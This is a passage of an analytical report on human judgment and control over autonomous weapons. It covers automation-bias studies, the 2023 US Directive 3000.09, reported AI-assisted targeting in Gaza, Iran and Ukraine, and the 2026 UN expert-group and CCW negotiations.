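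The operator in the Tehran case faced several pressures at once. Iran had just fired missiles at bases housing US troops in Iraq and expected retaliation. According to an Iranian commander, air defense crews were on their highest alert and had heard several times that cruise missiles were coming. The operator of a short-range Tor-M1 system tried to get authorization but could not reach headquarters, and had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data. The crew fired, and all 176 people aboard the airliner died. It is unclear whether the system was in manual or automatic mode. Bode and Watts think the official claim that the crew mistook the airliner for a cruise missile suggests manual mode, because the two fly so differently that the software would have distinguished them. If so, a human was in the loop, and fear, isolation and lack of time probably mattered more than trust in a computer.

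The study covers conditions that no laboratory can reproduce, but it can't show how often supervision fails. Bode and Watts chose the four systems because they had failed, and did not compare them with engagements in which a crew correctly held fire or overruled the machine. The error rate also depends on the denominator. Two of the Patriot's 11 engagements in 2003 hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18%, which the US Army called unacceptable, but two errors look rare against the campaign's 41,000 coalition sorties. The study also doesn't establish that crews with less automation would have done better, especially against ballistic missiles.

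### Who follows a machine's advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries across North America, Europe, Asia and Oceania, including China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which the aircraft's features were partly or fully hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to decide. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right.

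How often people switched their answers after AI advice depended on what they knew about AI. On Horowitz and Kahn's index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience, the predicted rate of switching was 20% for people at the bottom, 25% for those with a modest background and 16% for those at the top. They interpret this as a little knowledge making people overconfident. People also switched more often when they heard that the adviser was well tested. Those who got every practice round right switched after 18% of AI suggestions, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

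Switching answers does not by itself show automation bias, because the advice was sometimes right. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than guessing, so many of them had good reason to take advice. Horowitz and Kahn defended surveying the public by arguing that there was no reason to expect military personnel to do this task differently.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) casts doubt on that assumption. The study gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer by eye, the cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9.0%. The predicted rates were 8.3% and 18.2% when counting only rounds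 in which the AI was wrong and adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. The cadets also switched almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the civilians switched about equally often for both.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time, which they call algorithm aversion. This figure is probably too high. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. But 702 people did five easier rounds each, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so there would be about 1,560 rounds with AI advice in total (702 × 5 × 4/9). Since they counted 1,592 rounds, they seem to have included people who already agreed with the AI and kept their answer. Rejecting good advice is still a danger. Kahn and colleagues cite Iran Air Flight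 655, in which, by their account, the Aegis system correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output.

The cadet study is the better guide to soldiers, but it doesn't prove that training made the difference. The cadets all attended one American academy, took the test three years after the civilians, and were much better at recognizing the aircraft. They identified 77% correctly during practice, compared with 52% for the civilians. They were also students answering a survey for a little course credit, not air defense crews.

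Another reason both experiments probably understate the problem in combat is that participants formed their own opinion before they saw any advice, whereas a Patriot crew sees a track that the computer has already labeled. No participant had to watch a screen for hours, feared being hit or had to halt a weapon that was about to fire. Kahn and colleagues note that they could not test failures to act, which is how a person on the loop fails. The results therefore provide some evidence about a human in the loop who receives advice, but very little about a human on the loop with a veto.

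### The 2023 directive

On January 25, 2023, the Department of Defense replaced its 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons with a new version of Directive 3000.09, which mainly changed details. The central standard is still "appropriate levels of human judgment", and most autonomous weapons still need senior approval twice.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Name for a weapon on the loop | Human-supervised | Operator-supervised |
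| "Specific target group" | Not defined | A discrete group, such as one formation of tanks, but not every tank of a certain model |
| Supervised weapon defending an uncrewed vehicle or vessel | Senior review | No senior review if it targets only equipment |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other conditions |
| Waiver | For "urgent military operational need", but not of the legal review | For "urgent military need", with no exception for the legal review |
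| AI | No separate principles | Five ethical principles |

"Operator-supervised" changes only the name, since the directive defines an operator as a person. The definition of a target group matters more, because it rules out the wider reading of the 2012 text, under which choosing a model of tank could count as selecting the targets. But a ship's gun on an uncrewed boat, which previously would have needed review, no longer needs it if an operator supervises the gun and it fires only at equipment.

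Different officials now conduct the reviews, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in place of the chairman, and a working group advises them. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change substantially. Any of the four reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense for a waiver. The waiver clause no longer excludes the legal review from what can be waived, although the directive separately requires a legal review of every weapon. The AI principles call for responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable systems. Governability includes the ability to disengage or switch off a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways.

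The directive's new limit on area comes closest to Article 36's concerns. A weapon must finish its engagement within the time and area that the commander and operator intend, or stop or request more input. But the directive sets no maximum, so a commander may order a wide search.

Human Rights Watch welcomed the limit on area but considered the directive inadequate. The directive still didn't explain what "appropriate" meant or who would decide, and it prohibited nothing outright. Human Rights Watch wanted a ban on weapons that operate without meaningful human control and on autonomous weapons that target people, and rules to keep all other autonomous weapons under meaningful human control. The directive permits both kinds of weapon that Human Rights Watch wanted banned if senior officials approve.

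Human Rights Watch also criticized the department for deleting several references to "control", which it thought covered both judgment and the physical ability to act on it. A Pentagon official told campaigners at a briefing that the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgment, and that it was "cleaner" to focus on judgment. The department's broader defense, which the US delegation made in 2018, is that no single level of human involvement suits every weapon, so officials should test and review each weapon in context. A contributor to War on the Rocks, a national security site, supports part of that reasoning, arguing that human control is sometimes impossible, or an illusion that distracts from other ways of making AI safer.

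Human Rights Watch's objection to the new definition of "unintended engagement" is weaker. The group argued that the definition covered attacks on the wrong target but no longer covered other unintended harm, such as damage to civilian infrastructure. The official replied that the department had meant to broaden the term. The 2023 definition still includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage", so it covers at least some of the harm the group thought it left out.

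The complaint about secrecy is harder for the Pentagon to answer, because its case depends on the reviews. In 2019 a department spokesperson said that no weapon had been required to go through senior review. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official would not comment on individual weapons. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the "appropriate levels" standard had ever stopped or changed a weapon.

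## War use and new wording, 2024 to 2026

Reports from Gaza, Iran and Ukraine between 2024 and 2026 describe two ways of using AI to choose targets. In Gaza and Iran, software reportedly proposed targets for people to approve, sometimes faster than anyone could check them properly. In Ukraine, drones killed without anyone's approval. The UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) deal only with the second kind. By September 2026 the UN's expert group, the GGE, had agreed on a text, after deleting several of the safeguards in its drafts.

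### Approved lists and unapproved kills

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Israel's army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources, six Israeli intelligence officers, described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a strike, mostly to confirm that the person was male. They said the army knew that about one name in ten was wrong. The army denied using any AI system to identify militants. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to verify every target independently.

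If the officers are right, a human was in the loop for every strike, because someone approved each target. But confirming that the target is a man catches an error only when the software picked a woman. It would not catch the error when the target is a male police officer or rescue worker whose phone records resemble a militant's, a kind of mistake the officers said Lavender made.

The figures from Iran are larger and harder to interpret. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) recounts a Washington Post report that the US military used the AI company Anthropic's chatbot to identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war. A single reviewer working without a break would have had about 86 seconds per target (86,400 seconds ÷ 1,000). Twenty reviewers dividing the list would have had almost half an hour per target. The number of reviewers is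 unknown, and so is how many of the targets analysts had already examined before the war.

Ukraine's drones, by contrast, killed without human approval in a 2024 test, so there was no reviewer to rush. A human was on the loop if an operator could still have called off the attack, and out of the loop otherwise. Activists say that armies have used drones that strike independently in a few places but have not deployed them widely, the Associated Press reports in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026).

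The legal difference is that Lavender, as the officers described it, informs a decision to attack, while the drone carries out the attack. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) treats only the drone as a weapon, subject to the rules on weapons. A UN agreement on LAWS could therefore restrict the Ukrainian drones but not the Israeli and American target lists, even though the lists have probably led to many more attacks. The general law on attacks still applies to both.

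### A US policy under revision

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its autonomous weapons policy within 90 days. According to Yu, the Pentagon had not released a new text by late September. That left the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 in place, with its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment".

The Senate's defense bill has provisions on human responsibility, but they will bind the Pentagon only if they remain in the final law. A statute would be a firmer safeguard than the directive, because the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive or waive the senior review.

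Anthropic and the Pentagon were in a dispute in early 2026 after the company refused to let its models be used in fully autonomous weapons, arguing that current models were not reliable enough. The Pentagon wanted permission to use the models for any lawful purpose, and held that a supplier should not set limits on military operations.

### Three versions of human control

In Geneva, the compromise between the campaigners' "control" and the Americans' "judgment" was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated December 18, calls for it so that the use and effects of LAWS comply with international law, and lists five measures that states should take:

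- A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a person assesses the legal obligations, with due regard for ethics.
- Users can anticipate and control the effects, for example by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention.
- People can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can destroy or disable itself.
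- The weapon stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

None of these requires a person to approve a target or watch the weapon. A munition that circles for an hour looking for radars could comply if someone had set its area and target type beforehand and it disabled itself at the end. The draft is closer to Article 36's demand for limits on what a weapon may do based on one human judgment, although it sets no maximum for any of these limits.

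The next important version was the draft report that UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, dates to July 7. It kept human judgement and control but dropped the restriction to military objects. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called for restoring the restriction as a limit to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and warships. This would exclude objects such as a bus, which becomes a military objective while it carries troops but may be carrying civilians again by the time a weapon finds it.

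Unlike the December draft, the July draft also required that LAWS be adequately predictable and reliable, as well as traceable and explainable. Human Rights Watch, in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or strengthen it, and to put the word "human" before both "judgment" and "control".

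In the final week the chair proposed "control and human judgment" instead. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel supported the change because the old phrase was easy to read as ongoing human control over the weapon. Britain argued that human control is only one of the controls a lawful attack may need, and that the essential thing is to keep the judgment human. Greece, Panama and Canada preferred the old phrase but would accept the new one, Canada only if the rest of the paragraph kept people's role in deciding how much control was necessary.

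An Irish proposal would have gone further than either phrase by requiring that people keep the capacity to act on their judgment throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore objected that this was impossible in air defense, where threats arrive within seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene meaningfully. That objection is fair for a ship's gun under missile attack but much weaker for a drone that searches a district for hours, so a single rule for both would be either too strict for the gun or too lax for the drone.

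The ICRC agreed that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon. But it held that people must control the weapon's effects in a specific attack, and that the listed measures were the minimum needed to do so. Canada did not regard the measures as existing obligations or as ones that must all be met together. This disagreement probably matters more than the order of the words, because a commander who may choose among the measures can leave out any that are inconvenient.

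### What the experts deleted

On September 3 the chair removed a paragraph under which states were not to make, acquire or transfer LAWS that cannot be used lawfully. According to a United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like treaty language, while "should" risked weakening states' existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the loss but could accept the text. Switzerland called the text a minimum and warned against weakening it further.

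The text later also lost its requirement of predictable and reliable operation, along with provisions on ethics and on human review before an attack on targets that AI had selected. According to Yu, The Washington Post reported that American and Russian diplomats rewrote the text intensively in the last 15 hours, in a closed meeting with the cameras off. Each country reportedly brought about ten legal experts, nearly twice as many people as other delegations had.

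The *Post* relied on anonymous sources, and neither government answered its questions. But statements on the record give its account some support. Armenia welcomed the safeguards on reliability on September 3, so they were still in the text a day before the end. At a meeting the following week, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that important paragraphs had been deleted and that "a few delegations", which it did not name, had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

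The "human review" that was reportedly deleted may have been the December draft's requirement that a person assess the legal obligations, particularly with regard to the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. That clause didn't require anyone to look at each target before the weapon fired, so a commander could have met it before launch. If so, the experts removed an explicit duty of legal assessment, not a rule that kept a human in the loop.

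The GGE adopted its report by consensus on September 4. The table compares it with the two drafts.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft | Report of September 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central phrase | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Human judgement and control | Control and human judgment |
| Limits on target type, time and area | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limit on number of engagements | Yes | Yes | Apparently dropped |
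| Military objects only | Yes | Dropped | Apparently not restored |
| Regard for ethics | Yes | Yes | Reportedly deleted |
| Predictable and reliable operation | Not included | Yes | Reportedly deleted |
| Means of stopping the weapon | Deactivation, or self-destruction or similar | Deactivation or neutralization | The same, where feasible |
| Not making or transferring unlawful LAWS | Yes | Yes | Deleted |

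The US part in this looks odd beside its own 2023 directive, which lists reliability and traceability among its principles for AI. But it is consistent with the US delegation's argument since 2018 that each government should set such standards for itself.

Türkiye stated its reading of the report before the group adopted it, according to the United Nations transcript of the session. It said the references to control and human judgment create no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also said a weapon could act autonomously within mission parameters that a person had authorized, including for navigation and "self-protection". The first two points are close to what the ICRC itself had said. The third could be broad, since a weapon might protect itself by firing at whatever it identifies as a threat.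 A week later, Russia said that human control was important but that states should decide its forms and methods.

### What counts as LAWS

The report also contains the group's first agreed description of LAWS, which it calls a characterization. A LAWS combines one or more weapons with technological components "operating together". The combination must be "capable of" identifying a target, selecting it and engaging it with lethal results, all without its operator's intervention.

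A system falls outside the characterization when the people planning or carrying out the attack choose the specific target, or specific group of targets, and the timing. The chair explained that a specific group is one those people have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they give the system only a category and it identifies the objects in that category, it is still a LAWS. The 2023 US directive makes the same distinction. On this reading, the radar-hunting munition is a LAWS unless someone has chosen the particular radars. The characterization rules out Dehn's view that programming in a target's features amounts to selecting it.

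The chair also insisted that "capable of" applies to the whole description, so a system's purpose or main function is irrelevant. The characterization differs in this from the loop terms, which describe the mode in use. A Patriot battery is still capable of firing by itself while its crew approves every shot. The exclusion for chosen targets presumably exempts those shots, but the system would become a LAWS when someone changes a setting.

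In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), published on the law blog EJIL: Talk!, Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, objects to both new phrases. Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, which Sari takes to mean parts the weapon needs in order to work. Under that wording, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not be part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without it. The new phrase "operating together" is looser. In a network where one sensor spots a target, another confirms it and the nearest launcher fires, the parts may change from one attack to the next, so nobody can say in advance which combination is the weapon. The chair maintained that the new words meant the same as the old ones.

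The words "capable of" widen the description further. Read literally, they could cover a sensor or analytical software merely because it might one day supply data to an autonomous weapon. States might then have to review such equipment under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires a legal review of new weapons. Sari doesn't consider this breadth a flaw in itself, but thinks it's unclear whether the experts intended it.

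Sari's working paper raises a more basic difficulty with the word "select". Armed forces narrow their targets in stages, and people usually handle the early stages, so even a highly autonomous weapon only finishes a selection they began. Sari therefore argues that a definition should focus on how the operator and the machine divide the work.

The division matters because the law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. Sari breaks this duty into gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding the target's legal status and establishing which particular object is the target. A commander can decide before launch that enemy air defense radars are lawful targets but can't verify a particular radar that the munition hasn't found yet. In Sari's view, the duty therefore cannot end when someone activates the weapon. Sari says the ICRC holds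 that people must complete the verification before launch and may never delegate legal assessments to a machine.

If Sari is right, either a person must look again after the weapon has found something, which puts a human back in the loop, or the weapon must do part of the verifying, a task the ICRC reserves for people. Both options make it harder to defend the American argument that judgment before launch can be enough.

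### The 2026 Review Conference

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from November 16 to decide what to do with the report. They finished after 4 a.m. on Saturday, November 21, according to a Reuters story in The News International, *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks* (2026). Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and diplomats spent much of the last night on a few words.

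The states endorsed the September text and gave the GGE two more years. The group's previous mandate covered only elements of an instrument. Under the new one, it is to write the instrument itself, by consensus and "without prejudging its nature". The word "negotiate" does not appear, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the final document. The GGE must report in 2028 and recommend whether states should adopt the result as a binding protocol.

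The competing proposals had been far apart:

| Proposal | Product | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference document | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
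| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided legal form | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The United States argued that governments could revise a non-binding text as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomy could reduce the danger to civilians. The seven states replied, in effect, that twelve years of discussion were enough and that negotiators could settle the remaining points. These include two bans the ICRC still wants, one on autonomous weapons that target people and one on those whose behavior users cannot predict.

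Most governments sided with the seven. Reuters reported that around 100 countries supported binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a similar count halfway through the conference. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the meeting, as welcoming a mandate to "begin drafting an instrument". Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

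Any one of the 128 parties can block a binding protocol again in 2028, and some observers want states to consider negotiating elsewhere. There may be enough votes to do so. On October 29 a committee of the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority, voted 163 to 5 to urge the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. A treaty negotiated in another forum would not need their consent, but it would bind only the states that joined it.
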